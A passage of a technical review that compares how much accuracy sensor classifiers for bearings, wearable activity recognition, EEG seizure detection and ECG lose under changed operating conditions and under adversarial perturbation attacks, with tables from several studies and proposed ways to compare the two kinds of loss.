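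For comparison, they also trained each network on labelled data from the new condition and again tested it on new bearings. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 33%.

| Change | Network | Trained at old condition, sampled in time | Trained at old condition, sampled by shaft angle | Trained at new condition, sampled in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 rpm | Fourier operator | 36 | 61 | 97 |
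| 900 rpm | Convolutional | 38 | 43 | 65 |
| Lower torque | Fourier operator | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Lower torque | Convolutional | 81 | 91 | 81 |
| Lower force | Fourier operator | 93 | 93 | 97 |
| Lower force | Convolutional | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Changing the speed reduced both networks' accuracy to nearly chance. Changing the torque or force lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points compared with training in the new condition. Those changes don't move the peaks, so their smaller effect is consistent with moving peaks causing the loss.

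The operator's errors fit this explanation too. At 900 rpm it labelled every healthy window correctly but identified only 3% of the windows with outer-ring damage and 4% of those with inner-ring damage. It labelled nearly all the other damaged windows healthy and rarely confused the two kinds of damage.

After order tracking, the operator recognised 74% of the outer-ring windows and 84% of the inner-ring windows, but only 24% of the healthy ones. Order tracking had moved the fault peaks back to the positions the operator used, but something else in the signal still changed with speed, and the operator raised false alarms. To check that the operator used the fault peaks, Nagaswetha and Pathak removed a narrow band around 3.05 orders from the test windows. Recognition of outer-ring damage fell from 74% to 33%, while removing bands without fault peaks changed accuracy by less than one percentage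 point.

Order tracking also needs an accurate value for the shaft speed. A 1% error lowered the operator's accuracy from 61% to 51%, and a 2% error eliminated the gain. The convolutional network gained little even with the correct speed. Nagaswetha and Pathak tried 27 combinations of its width, depth and learning rate, but none exceeded 44% accuracy at the new speed, and they did not establish why.

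Part of the remaining error may arise because vibration usually gets stronger with speed. Wheat and colleagues corrected for both effects on an electric motor used as a starter and generator. They aligned the harmonics by choosing the window length as above. Then they fitted a quadratic function of speed and load to each harmonic's strength in healthy bearings, and subtracted the fitted values from all the data.

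The test used new bearings at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 rpm, under conditions absent from training. A nearest-neighbour classifier, much simpler than a deep network, distinguished healthy bearings from faulty ones with 58% accuracy on ordinary spectra and 94% after both corrections. The 94% figure comes from only 18 combinations of bearing and speed. The classifier got 17 of them entirely right and one, a healthy bearing at 3,000 rpm, entirely wrong.

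### Seven industrial tasks

Goodarzi and colleagues measured the effect of changed conditions on a wider range of equipment. They used one sensor per task and held out one group at a time:

| Task | Signal | What was new in the test group |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing damage (CWRU) | Vibration | Motor load |
| Valve state in a hydraulic system | Pressure | Cooler performance |
| Accumulator pressure in the same system | Pressure | Cooler performance |
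| Wear of an electromechanical axis, in five stages | Sound | The axis itself |
| Damage to a carbon-fibre plate | Ultrasound | Position of the damage |
| Bearing damage (Paderborn) | Vibration | Speed, torque or force |
| Naphthalene concentration | Gas sensor | Amount of ethanol in the air |

The researchers compared four types of network: a multilayer perceptron, a plain convolutional network, a ResNet and a WaveNet. The ResNet adds shortcuts between layers. WaveNet, originally designed to generate audio, uses filters that skip samples to cover long stretches of signal. They tuned each network with an automatic search limited to 100 settings or one hour.

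The classical alternative calculates features such as averages or frequency components, keeps the most useful ones and passes them to a simple classifier. Goodarzi and colleagues tried 70 combinations of seven ways to extract features, five ways to select them and two classifiers.

When whole groups were held out, some models kept the near-perfect accuracy seen on shuffled windows, but only across motor loads on CWRU and across cooler settings for the valve. The best classical models reached 97% for the valve and 85% for the accumulator. On the electromechanical axis, every method trained on three axes and tested on a fourth fell close to 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing among five equally common wear stages.

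The CWRU test reuses the same bearings at every load. The shaft also slows by only 3.7% from the lightest load to the heaviest, so the fault peaks barely move.

According to the paper's abstract, classical models did better than the networks on four of the seven tasks. In the results section, they are ahead on both hydraulic tasks and the carbon-fibre plate, and narrowly behind on CWRU, Paderborn and naphthalene. The remaining task, the electromechanical axis, would then be the fourth win, but a lead there means little because no model did much better than guessing.

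The comparison may also overstate the classical models' accuracy. Their published score comes from the best of 70 versions, apparently chosen by accuracy on the held-out groups. An engineer with no labelled data from the new condition could not choose a version this way. On the hydraulic tasks, the best and worst versions differed by about 60 percentage points.

Simple models may do well here because they have fewer opportunities to learn irrelevant details of the cooler setting than a deep network trained on a small dataset. Of the best classical models, 44% used fewer than 20 features. The best valve model used only four, all from the part of the signal where the valve switches. Goodarzi and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

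The plain convolutional network had the highest accuracy overall, but WaveNet did best on the two vibration datasets, where the multilayer perceptron did worst.

### When a network recognises the bearing

A network can score well on known bearings just by recognising each one, because manufacture and mounting give every bearing a signature that appears in all its recordings. In the Paderborn test with nine bearings, a network could label every shuffled window correctly by learning the nine signatures, but this would not help it classify a tenth bearing.

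Real networks probably learn something about the damage as well as about the individual bearings. Nagaswetha and Pathak's two networks did equally well on bearings they had trained on, each labelling 100% of windows correctly in new recordings. On new bearings, the Fourier operator reached 95% to 97% when trained in the test condition, but the convolutional network reached only 65% to 81%. Nagaswetha and Pathak didn't run a shuffled test, so the drops from known to new bearings give only a rough idea of how much shuffling inflates a score.

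A clean test is harder to run on CWRU because holding out a bearing also holds out its damage size. Nagaswetha and Pathak trained on two sizes and tested on the third, at a different load. The convolutional network labelled every window correctly when the smallest size was held out, but neither of their two networks reliably recognised outer-ring damage when the middle size was held out, even after training on labelled data from the test load. Engineers had earlier found several recordings of that size difficult or impossible to diagnose by conventional envelope analysis, so new operating conditions are not the only problem with these recordings.

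### Six changes in one benchmark

In a 2026 conference paper, *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik compared six kinds of change on the same two bearing datasets. They assigned whole recordings to training or testing before cutting them into windows. They scored the models by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes so that rare faults count as much as common ones. The table gives the best score, in per cent, for deep networks and for classical models.

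| What was new in the test | Dataset | Classes | Deep networks | Classical models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor load | CWRU | 4 | 100 | 99 |
| Real damage instead of artificial damage | Paderborn | 3 | 64 | 63 |
| Speed of 900 rpm instead of 1,500 rpm | Paderborn | 4 | 54 | 49 |
| Size of the damage | CWRU | 3 | 51 | 40 |
| Sampling rate of 48,000 instead of 12,000 per second | CWRU | 3 | 36 | 23 |
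| Bearing | Paderborn | 4 | 33 | 36 |

If the classes were equally common, guessing would be correct about 33% of the time with three classes and 25% with four. The networks were therefore little better than guessing after a change of sampling rate or bearing.

A new sampling rate lowers accuracy because it changes the number of samples in each vibration cycle. A window of 2,048 samples covers about five turns of the shaft at the lower rate but only slightly more than one at the higher rate. A 3,000-hertz vibration takes 4 samples per cycle at the lower rate and 16 at the higher rate, where it looks like a 750-hertz vibration recorded at the lower rate. This is the same problem as a change in shaft speed, but by a factor of four. Knap and colleagues deliberately did not resample the recordings, but an engineer could convert both to a common rate and avoid much of the mismatch.

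The low score on new bearings is harder to explain, because Nagaswetha and Pathak's operator did well on new bearings from the same collection. Their task had three classes instead of four, and their network received the envelope of a full second of vibration. Knap and colleagues used raw windows of about an eighth of a second, which cover roughly three turns at 1,500 rpm. They also chose different test bearings, with only one per class. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study tests them separately.

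### New people and later recordings

For the HAROOD benchmark on body-worn sensors, Lu and colleagues trained 88,320 networks on six datasets, using 16 training methods with both a convolutional network and a transformer. The benchmark compares the methods with one another and not with accuracy under the original conditions, so it shows which changes are hard but not by how many percentage points each one lowers accuracy.

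Classifying data from people who weren't in the training set was a mild problem in some datasets and a serious one in others. On UCI-HAR, which has six activities recorded by a phone, all methods had similar and generally high accuracy. On USC-HAD, which has 12 activities, models with ordinary training reached 67% and 65% accuracy on two groups of new people. Results varied much more when the sensor was in a new position, and in those tests ordinary training did better than any method designed to cope with distribution shift.

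Lu and colleagues tested classifiers across time periods using muscle signals from people making hand gestures. They divided the recordings into four consecutive periods and held out one at a time. Ordinary training reached 73% accuracy, but the 16 methods ranged from 24% to 79%, so the choice of training method can matter more than the change in conditions. They warn that averaging accuracy over tasks that differ so much in difficulty may be misleading.

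Differences between sensor positions or between groups of people can also be measured directly from the data, without a classifier, but the results depend on the measure and the normalisation. On DSADS, a dataset of daily and sports activities, one measure was 0.73 between positions and 0.29 between groups of people after max–min normalisation. After z-score normalisation, the values were almost equal, at 0.027 and 0.025. On another measure, people differed more than positions under both normalisations. These distances are therefore a poor substitute for testing a trained model.

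### A phone in a new position

In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) compared testing on a new dataset with testing on a new phone position. In the first test, they trained on five phone datasets and tested on a sixth, so the people, phones and data collection methods all changed. In the second, they used a single dataset in which people carried phones at the thigh, shin, waist and upper arm. They trained on three positions and tested on the fourth, so the people and the type of phone stayed the same.

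With ordinary training, four networks averaged about 68% accuracy on a new dataset and 48% in a new position, compared with 17% for guessing among the six activities. Accuracy was therefore lower when only the position changed than when everything else changed at once. The scores of a simple classifier trained to tell the groups apart support this result. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable), data from two positions scored 0.91 on average, while data from two datasets with the same position scored 0.78.

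The comparison isn't quite even. In the test across datasets, the networks learned from five datasets recorded with phones at the waist, on the thigh or in a pocket, so training usually included the test position or one close to it. In the test across positions, the networks learned from one dataset and the test position was always new.

The phone's position greatly changed the signals from walking, running and climbing stairs, while those from sitting and standing remained fairly stable. Napoli and Borin tried many combinations of training methods, network changes and pretraining in more than 410,000 runs. The best combinations added only about three points on new datasets and five in new phone positions.

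### Turned and swapped sensors

A sensor can also be in roughly the right place but face the wrong way. Its accelerometer measures gravity as well as movement, so an axis that reads +9.8 metres per second squared while the wearer stands still reads −9.8 when the sensor is upside down. A network that learned to recognise standing from the first reading was not trained on the second. A box-shaped sensor can be worn in 24 orientations, since any of its six faces can lie against the body in four directions.

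Moving a watch to the other wrist mirrors the signal. In a common arrangement of the axes, one accelerometer axis changes sign while the other two stay the same. For the gyroscope, which measures rotation, the other two axes change sign instead.

Tang (2026), in *REFIT*, measured how such changes affect networks that use a single sensor. The networks were 84% accurate on new people who wore the sensor as in training. Accuracy fell to 20% when Tang artificially rotated the signals, to 40% when he changed the scale of each channel, and to 34% when he shifted each channel's zero level. The losses from scale and zero level are easy to repair. Recalculating the networks' internal normalisation on the new data raised accuracy to 80% and 86% respectively, but only to 34% for rotated signals.

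Real changes were less severe on average. Accuracy was 57% when the test sensor was on the opposite side of the body, and 65% when each person attached three of the nine sensors themselves and the experimenters attached the rest. Many of the sensors were probably in the right position, so the 65% average understates the loss of accuracy from a badly attached one.

In another test, networks that combined all nine sensors were 55% accurate on new people after the sensors had been reattached, and 96% accurate after Tang rotated the axes back and recalculated the normalisation. As in order tracking for bearings, a change of coordinates recovered much of the lost accuracy without any new labels.

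The method fails when the sensor moves to a different part of the body. Accuracy was 26% with recalculated normalisation, and correcting the axes raised it only to 27%. An ankle moves differently from a wrist, and no rotation turns one movement into the other. Differences in movement probably also explain why Sah and Ghasemzadeh's chest model did so badly on wrist windows.

### Brain signals from new people

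Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) surveys networks that classify these signals. It reports from earlier studies that accuracy can fall from above 95% to about 60% when networks are tested on people absent from training instead of on shuffled windows of the recordings.

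Part of this fall has the same cause as the inflated bearing results. In a dataset for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, each person has one fixed label, so a network can get the diagnosis right by recognising the person. People are easy to recognise from their EEG. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, a convolutional network picked the right person out of 40 in up to 63% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

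This shortcut doesn't work for detecting seizures or emotions, because each person passes through several states. Accuracy still drops on new people in those tasks, since the same state can look different in different brains.

### Comparing the losses

Some of these studies include a reference accuracy, which makes it possible to express the loss in percentage points:

| Change | Reference | Loss |
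|---|---|---|
| Torque or force on a bearing (Nagaswetha and Pathak) | Training in the new condition | 0 to 4 |
| Sensors put on by the wearer (Tang) | Sensor worn as in training | 20 |
| Sensor on the other side of the body (Tang) | Sensor worn as in training | 28 |
| New person, brain signals (Li and colleagues) | Shuffled windows | About 35 |
| Sensor on another part of the body (Tang) | Sensor worn as in training | 59 |
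| Shaft speed of 900 instead of 1,500 rpm (Nagaswetha and Pathak) | Training at 900 rpm | 27 to 61 |

The order is only approximate. Tang's figures come from different sets of recordings, and the brain-signal loss includes the inflation from shuffling. The number of labels also matters, because accuracy rarely falls far below chance. A classifier with three labels can lose about 67 points before reaching chance, and one with 19 labels can lose about 95. The convolutional network had the smaller loss from the speed change, but its accuracy had less room to fall because it reached only 65% even when trained at the new speed.

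Accuracy losses are consistently small only when the load changes at a nearly constant speed, and the evidence for this comes from just two test rigs. Results for new bearings vary too widely for a single figure to be meaningful. On the Paderborn recordings alone, Knap and colleagues' networks did little better than chance, while Nagaswetha and Pathak's operator was almost always right.

The effect of switching the sensor to the other side of the body varies nearly as much. In a separate test by Tang, accuracy ranged from 22% on DSADS to 68% on HuGaDB, a dataset from sensors on the legs. The accuracy lost on new people also depends heavily on the dataset, as HAROOD's results on UCI-HAR and USC-HAD show. On the electromechanical axis, accuracy for a completely new machine was close to guessing, which is a serious warning, but the result comes from only four devices.

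## Do attacks and condition changes cause similar failures?

Attack studies usually report a success rate, while studies of distribution shift report accuracy in the new condition. An 80% success rate is hard to compare with 57% accuracy because the first counts new errors and the second counts correct labels.

### One unit for both losses

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 windows correctly. An attack leaves 190 of them correct, so its success rate is 760/950 = 80%. On 1,000 windows from a new machine, the same classifier is 57% accurate. Dividing each fall in accuracy by the original accuracy gives the relative loss:

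relative loss = (original accuracy − new accuracy) / original accuracy

The relative drop in accuracy under the attack is (95 − 19)/95 = 80%, which equals the attack's success rate if the attack corrects none of the original mistakes. On the new machine, the relative drop is (95 − 57)/95 = 40%.

The relative loss doesn't account for how often guessing is right. With ten equally common labels, guessing is right 10% of the time, so the classifier lost 38 of its 85 percentage points above chance on the new machine, or 45%. With two equally common labels, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the classifier lost 38 of 45 points, or 84%, and is now only 7 points better than guessing.

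Even in the same unit, the two figures measure different things. An attacker picks the most harmful change it can find for each window, so 80% is the share of windows for which it found a harmful one. A new machine changes the signal in ways that don't depend on the classifier, and the 57% is an average over windows that have no unaltered originals. If the new machine produces more of the faults that are hard to recognise, accuracy falls even though the classifier recognises each type of fault as well as before.

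The attack figure also depends on ε, which the tester chooses. For the crystal-alignment network at CERN, the relative loss under PGD was 7% at half the usual limits, 15% at the usual limits and 58% at twice those limits. A 40% loss from a new machine would be larger than the attack loss in the first two cases but smaller in the third.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would run the same trained models on original and shifted data, and attack them on both. In the example, the attack leaves a fifth of the correct labels intact. If it did the same on the new machine, accuracy would fall from 57% to 11%. Accuracy well below 11% would mean that the new conditions had made the classifier easier to attack.

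The test also needs random noise with the same norm as the attack, to separate the effect of the attacker's choices from the effect of any disturbance to the signal. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (2022) includes Gaussian noise alongside FGSM and PGD, and the Tennessee Eastman study used random signs.

To find out whether the same models are weak in both respects, a tester can rank n models by their loss under attack and again by their loss under shift. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

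ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The test needs many models, because four models in random order would match perfectly one time in 24.

Accuracy on the original data can distort the result because it often predicts accuracy on shifted data. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) corrects for this by fitting a straight line that predicts shifted accuracy from original accuracy, then correlating other measures only with the variation the line doesn't explain. The amount of training data can distort the result in the same way. On a digit benchmark, *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022) found that larger training sets improved both adversarial robustness and accuracy on unfamiliar data.

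In image research, *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares robustness to attacks with robustness to 15 kinds of image corruption across 6,466 network designs. Accuracy under attack correlated fairly well with accuracy under every corruption except changes in contrast. Sensor research seems to have no comparable study, and few sensor studies measure the accuracy lost to both attacks and condition changes on the same trained models.

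### Heart signals from a second dataset

For example, Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs, and tested it without retraining on another collection, Chapman–Shaoxing. They attacked it on both collections with the smooth perturbations that Han, Hu and colleagues developed for heart signals. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Test data | Unaltered | Attacked |
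|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Chapman–Shaoxing | 0.546 | 0.392 |

The attack alone reduced the score by 33% of its original value, the new dataset alone by 31%, and both together by 51%. The first two figures are close, but the first depends on the attack budget, which Jia and Liao don't state for these results.

If the attack had removed the same share of the score on both datasets, the last entry would have been 0.365. The actual score was slightly higher, by about as much as scores varied between training runs. The new dataset therefore lowered the score without making the network noticeably easier to attack.

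The study doesn't test random noise of the same strength as the attacks. Its table covers only one network, so it can't show whether robust networks also perform better on new data. The second dataset may also differ in how common each diagnosis is, which would change the F1 score even if the network worked just as well. Results for seizure detectors show that this effect can be large.

### Four seizure detectors

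The *RobustSeiz* audit is the most detailed comparison of attacks and condition changes on the same sensor models. It covers four networks that detect epileptic seizures in EEG recordings, each tested on up to three public datasets it had not been trained on. The researchers altered the recordings in 36 ways. Of these alterations, 17 imitate differences in recording equipment and electrodes, 13 add noise or related artefacts, and six are FGSM attacks.

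The seizure detector EventNet scored an F1 of 0.71 on recordings from the Temple University collection, another part of which it had trained on, but only 0.46 on the Siena dataset. Seizures were eight times as frequent in the Temple recordings, and when there are fewer seizures to find, the same number of false alarms makes up a larger share of all alarms. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as on the Temple recordings, EventNet would have scored 0.42 on Siena. Rarer seizures therefore explain the whole drop, which could be mistaken for a serious loss from distribution shift. The ECG network's loss may partly have the same cause.

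The tests of the 36 alterations avoid this problem because the researchers compare each altered recording with its original. They count an alteration as harmful if F1 falls by at least 0.02 and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Alterations were harmful in 25% of the tests with changed recording conditions, 22% of those with noise and 67% of those with FGSM.

The audit also includes a noise control. At ε = 0.10, the FGSM perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power. White noise with that power lowered F1 by at most 0.03, while FGSM lowered it by up to 0.57. The control is approximate because the researchers added the noise to the raw recording, where a detector's filters could remove part of it, but applied FGSM after those filters.

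The next table shows how F1 changed on the Temple recordings under five of the alterations and under an FGSM attack (ε = 0.05) meant to hide seizures. The last column gives each alteration's rank correlation with FGSM, calculated from the four detectors' losses.

| Change | SeizureTransformer | EEGNet | EventNet | EEGWaveNet | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.09 | |
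| Slow noise from poor electrode contact, 200 µV | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.95 |
| Filter that keeps only 1–40 Hz | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.06 | 1.0 |
| White noise as strong as the signal | −0.11 | −0.47 | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.4 |
| Two electrodes lost (O1, O2) | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.4 |
| Strong mains hum | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.8 |

The detectors' ranking under FGSM almost matched their ranking under poor electrode contact but was nearly the reverse of their ranking under mains hum. Four detectors are too few for any one of these correlations to be reliable. EEGWaveNet's score also had the least room to fall, since it was only 0.36 originally, and the researchers suspect that gradient masking makes the model look more robust against FGSM than it is.

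FGSM and poor electrode contact reduced the scores of SeizureTransformer and EEGNet by similar amounts, but for different reasons. Both detectors divide each channel by its standard deviation over the whole recording. Slow noise increases that standard deviation, so the division shrinks the brain signal by a factor of

g = 1/√(1 + σₙ²/σₛ²)

where σₙ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the noise and the brain signal. If the noise is three times as strong as the brain signal, g is 0.32. Later filtering removes most of the noise but doesn't restore the brain signal's size. At 200 microvolts, the median g was 0.27 for SeizureTransformer and 0.15 for EEGNet, and both missed nearly all seizures. FGSM leaves the signal's size almost unchanged and instead uses the gradient to decide which way to move each sample.

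Ranking the 36 alterations by how much they hurt a detector gave similar results on the Temple and Siena recordings, with rank correlations of 0.86 for EEGNet and 0.74 for EventNet. Rank correlations between different detectors on the Temple recordings ranged from 0.15 to 0.71. A hospital therefore has to test its own detector to find out which disturbances to worry about.

### Bearing classifiers

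For bearings, the comparison has to use results from different papers. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, attacked six networks trained on the CWRU recordings. They used ten classes with 1,000 windows each, scaled the 2,048 samples in each window to between 0 and 1, and split the data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. All six networks were more than 99% accurate before the attack. The table gives the mean attack success rates in per cent.

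| Network | FGSM, any error | PGD, any error | FGSM, chosen label | PGD, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-kernel network of Zhang and colleagues | 98 | 100 | 16 | 30 |
| LeNet | 80 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Deep residual network | 92 | 95 | 20 | 31 |
| AlexNet | 66 | 96 | 13 | 97 |
| One-dimensional convolutional network | 86 | 94 | 19 | 0 |
| Recurrent network (BiLSTM) | 81 | 92 | 1 | 5 |

PGD looks more effective than FGSM here, but part of its success may come from its larger perturbations. Chen and Yan report the logarithm of the ratio of signal power to perturbation power instead of ε. For the wide-kernel network, this was 1.72 for FGSM and 0.73 for PGD, so the PGD perturbation had about ten times as much power.

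The perturbations may also be larger than they appear from these ratios. Samples scaled to between 0 and 1 typically lie around 0.5, and this constant offset adds to the signal's power. If Chen and Yan measured power on the scaled windows, FGSM changed each sample by roughly 0.07 and PGD by roughly 0.2, a fifth of the window's full range. Random noise that strong might also cause many errors, but they didn't test it.

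Targeted PGD attacks never succeeded against the one-dimensional convolutional network, but targeted FGSM attacks succeeded 19% of the time. PGD used more steps and a larger perturbation, so it should not have done worse, and its failure is weak evidence that the network resists targeted attacks.

A change in load is a common example of distribution shift in bearing research, as in *Adversarial adaptive 1-D convolutional neural networks for bearing fault diagnosis* (2018). On the CWRU recordings, however, a new load hardly affected the best models of Knap and colleagues and of Goodarzi and colleagues, while a new damage size or sampling rate harmed them far more.

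Attacks on bearing classifiers are not always worse than shifts. Chen and Yan had full access to the networks they attacked, but some perturbations that Lee and colleagues transferred from a different kind of network barely affected the wide-kernel network. Kim and colleagues warn against underestimating attacks, because FGSM and PGD make classifiers look more robust than they are when an attacker has to transfer the perturbations.

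The papers also differ in their networks and numbers of classes. Chen and Yan apparently didn't hold out any bearing or load when they split their data. The load tests also reuse the same bearings, so they have the leakage problem that Vieira and colleagues demonstrated.

The effect of this leakage on the attack results is less clear. A network that recognises individual bearings by faint details may be easier to fool than one that recognises the impacts from a damaged spot. Testing this would require attacking networks on data from new bearings and counting only the windows they label correctly before the attack.

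### Activity recognition

Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, combined PGD with a Carlini–Wagner attack and changed only one sensor's data at a time. On the MHEALTH recordings, their attack produced the chosen label for 96% of windows. It succeeded almost 100% of the time when they changed accelerometer data and between 91% and 96% of the time when they changed magnetometer data.

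The networks that Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained on some of the people in MHEALTH were 81% accurate on others. Even a network with perfect accuracy on the people in its training data would have lost only 19 percentage points on new users, so the attack did far more damage than a change of user. Their chest model's poor results on wrist data suggest that moving the sensor does damage closer to the attack's.

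These comparisons use different networks, and an attack on one sensor can't show how much worse the same network would perform on a new user. In the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, the loss from new users also varies widely between datasets.

How easily a classifier can be attacked also depends on its task. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) tested networks that recognise people or their activities from how a body disturbs Wi-Fi signals between two antennas. Across five network designs and four datasets, activity recognition was very easy to attack, while person identification was much harder. Success rates fell sharply when they limited the perturbations to changes that radio signals could physically undergo. Digital attacks without this limit can therefore make the gap between attack and shift look larger than it would be in practice.

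### Why attacks can push accuracy below chance

A successful attack can push accuracy well below chance because it steers predictions away from the correct label. The wide-kernel bearing network got almost nothing right under PGD. The phone-tap networks were at most 0.5% accurate, whereas guessing among 50 users would have given 2%.

Accuracy under a severe shift more often falls close to chance. This happened to both of Nagaswetha and Pathak's bearing networks at a new shaft speed, and to every model tested on a new electromechanical axis. The new conditions make the signal less informative to the network, but they aren't chosen to make every predicted label wrong.

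A network can have near-chance accuracy without guessing at random. At the new shaft speed, the Fourier operator labelled nearly everything healthy, so a maintenance team would rarely see it report damage.

Accuracy after a shift can also fall below chance if the change systematically swaps two labels. For example, if a classifier distinguishes "lid open" from "lid closed" by the sign of one sensor axis, mounting the sensor upside down makes every prediction wrong. Some attacks, however, leave accuracy above chance. Under attack, the Tennessee Eastman networks stayed well above the 3% expected from guessing among 29 labels. A single accuracy figure therefore isn't enough to identify the cause of a failure.

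### Which labels and signals are affected

Attacks and condition changes both cause systematic errors, but the wrong labels often differ. In Chen and Yan's untargeted attacks, the wrong labels clustered in a few classes: medium and large damage to the ball, and large damage to the inner or outer ring. They suggest that turning one fault into another is easier than making a fault look healthy, because healthy windows look clearly different from some of the faulty ones. At the new shaft speed, most damaged bearings were classified as healthy, which is a more dangerous mistake than confusing one fault with another.

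A small attack on summary features can also make a classifier mistake one fault for another. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021), FGSM with ε = 0.03 made a random forest classify inner-ring damage as outer-ring damage. The attack raised one feature from 0.18 to 0.21 and lowered another from 0.43 to 0.40. A nearest-neighbour classifier was the most robust in that study, so the errors depend on the model as well as the attack.

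For wearable sensors, attacks and condition changes have more in common. The 2025 attack on MHEALTH succeeded every time on high-movement activities and 66% to 100% of the time on sedentary ones. Moving a phone to a new position also changes the signals from walking and running much more than those from sitting and standing. It is less clear which sensor is most vulnerable, because accelerometers rank first in the attack paper's abstract, but heart sensors are more vulnerable than multi-axis motion sensors according to its introduction.

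An attacker can also choose the direction of the error. On the Temple recordings, FGSM attacks designed to hide seizures cut EEGNet's sensitivity from 0.58 to 0.02. Those designed to trigger alarms raised the false-alarm rate up to tenfold. Noise from poor electrode contact could suppress alarms from EEGNet and SeizureTransformer but not trigger extra ones. White noise instead raised EventNet's false alarms 17-fold on the Siena recordings.

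Silenced detectors also took longer to detect the seizures they still caught. Under FGSM, SeizureTransformer's median delay grew from 9 to 71 seconds. Poor electrode contact added 24 seconds to EEGNet's delay and left it detecting only 10 of the 196 seizures it had originally found. With few alarms and no sign of a detector fault, ward staff could easily assume that patients were having few seizures.

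### Loosened bolts and a misaligned sensor

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied a case between attack and shift. During planned production stops at a Greek fibre factory, they deliberately disturbed a fan or its sensor in five ways. They call these disturbances physical adversarial attacks, but they chose them to imitate maintenance errors and the early signs of common faults, without using the network's gradients or setting a perturbation budget.

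The networks classified the fan as normal or as having a bearing fault, an unbalanced impeller or a cracked support. Once a minute, the system recorded four seconds of vibration, reduced the recording to four features, and added the motor's speed, temperature and current. Each window contained 10 or 50 of these readings. The table shows the label that a 50-layer ResNet gave most often after each change.

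| Physical change | Most frequent label | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved by 5 mm and turned by about 15° | Normal | 50% |
| Loosened bolt at the motor's foot | Cracked support | 67% |
| New bearing fitted on a worn shaft | Normal | 69% |
| Loosened bearing cap | Bearing fault | 61% |
| Small magnet attached to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89% |

These labels mostly make physical sense. A loose bolt weakens the support, and a magnet on one side of an impeller unbalances it. A gradient attack need not resemble the fault that the network predicts. The worn shaft is more worrying, because the fan had a real defect that the network usually missed. The machine with the misaligned sensor was normal, so the 36% of predictions of a cracked support were false alarms.

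Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues summarise such results with an index that averages the largest share in each row, which gives 67% for this network. They treat a high value as a sign of vulnerability. But the index measures how consistently a network responds to a disturbance, regardless of whether the label is useful. A network that recognised the magnet as an imbalance every time would be rated more vulnerable than one that guessed among the four labels. The index therefore can't serve as the relative loss that the common unit requires.

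None of the network's four classes was a correct label for the disturbances, so the study can't measure a loss of accuracy to compare with the earlier ones. It also covers only one fan, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiments to measure how much the results vary. It does show that a deliberate physical change can produce much the same errors as an accidental one, because the network responds to the altered vibration, whatever its cause.

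### Does the network's confidence reveal the problem?

If a classifier became less certain whenever it failed, staff could check the doubtful cases. The seizure audit tested whether this happens in the two detectors that use dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The researchers left dropout on during testing, ran each detector five times on each recording and measured how often the runs agreed.

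Only 13 of the 53 harmful changes lowered this measure of certainty, and most of them were changes in filtering or sampling. Certainty rose in 23 cases, usually because noise or a lost electrode made the detector label seizures as background more consistently. It stayed about the same in the other 17, of which 16 were FGSM attacks. Even the reliable changes in certainty were tiny. For example, poor electrode contact cut EEGNet's F1 by 0.52 but raised its certainty by 0.003.

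Rerunning EEGNet with parts switched off distinguished FGSM's false alarms from ordinary ones. With ε of at least 0.05, between 1% and 11% of these runs repeated FGSM's false alarms, compared with 95% or more for the ordinary ones. The attack probably fits the complete network too closely to fool the partial versions. An attacker who knew about this check could optimise the perturbation against many partial versions, but the audit didn't test this.

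High confidence offers little protection on wearable sensors either. In the 2025 attack on MHEALTH, vulnerability rose with the model's confidence (correlation 0.71).

### Do adversarial tests miss realistic changes?

*Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that adversarial tests predict industrial reliability poorly because carefully chosen perturbations rarely occur naturally. It proposes testing networks with ordinary disturbances instead, such as drift, noise, missing data and irregular sampling. Each disturbance affects a tenth of the sensors, with severity s rising from 0 to 1.

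Their score for one disturbance is the average, over all severities, of the original error divided by the error after the disturbance. If the error rises steadily until it has doubled at full severity, the score is

∫₀¹ 1/(1 + s) ds = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Multiplying the scores for all disturbances gives the network's overall robustness, so one complete failure brings the total close to zero.

This makes disturbances easier to compare, but it has a similar weakness to the relative loss. A classifier whose error rate rises from 1% to 5% at full severity would have a ratio of 0.2. One whose error rate rises from 20% to 40% would have a ratio of 0.5 and look more robust, although it makes eight times as many errors. The score therefore has to be reported with the original accuracy.

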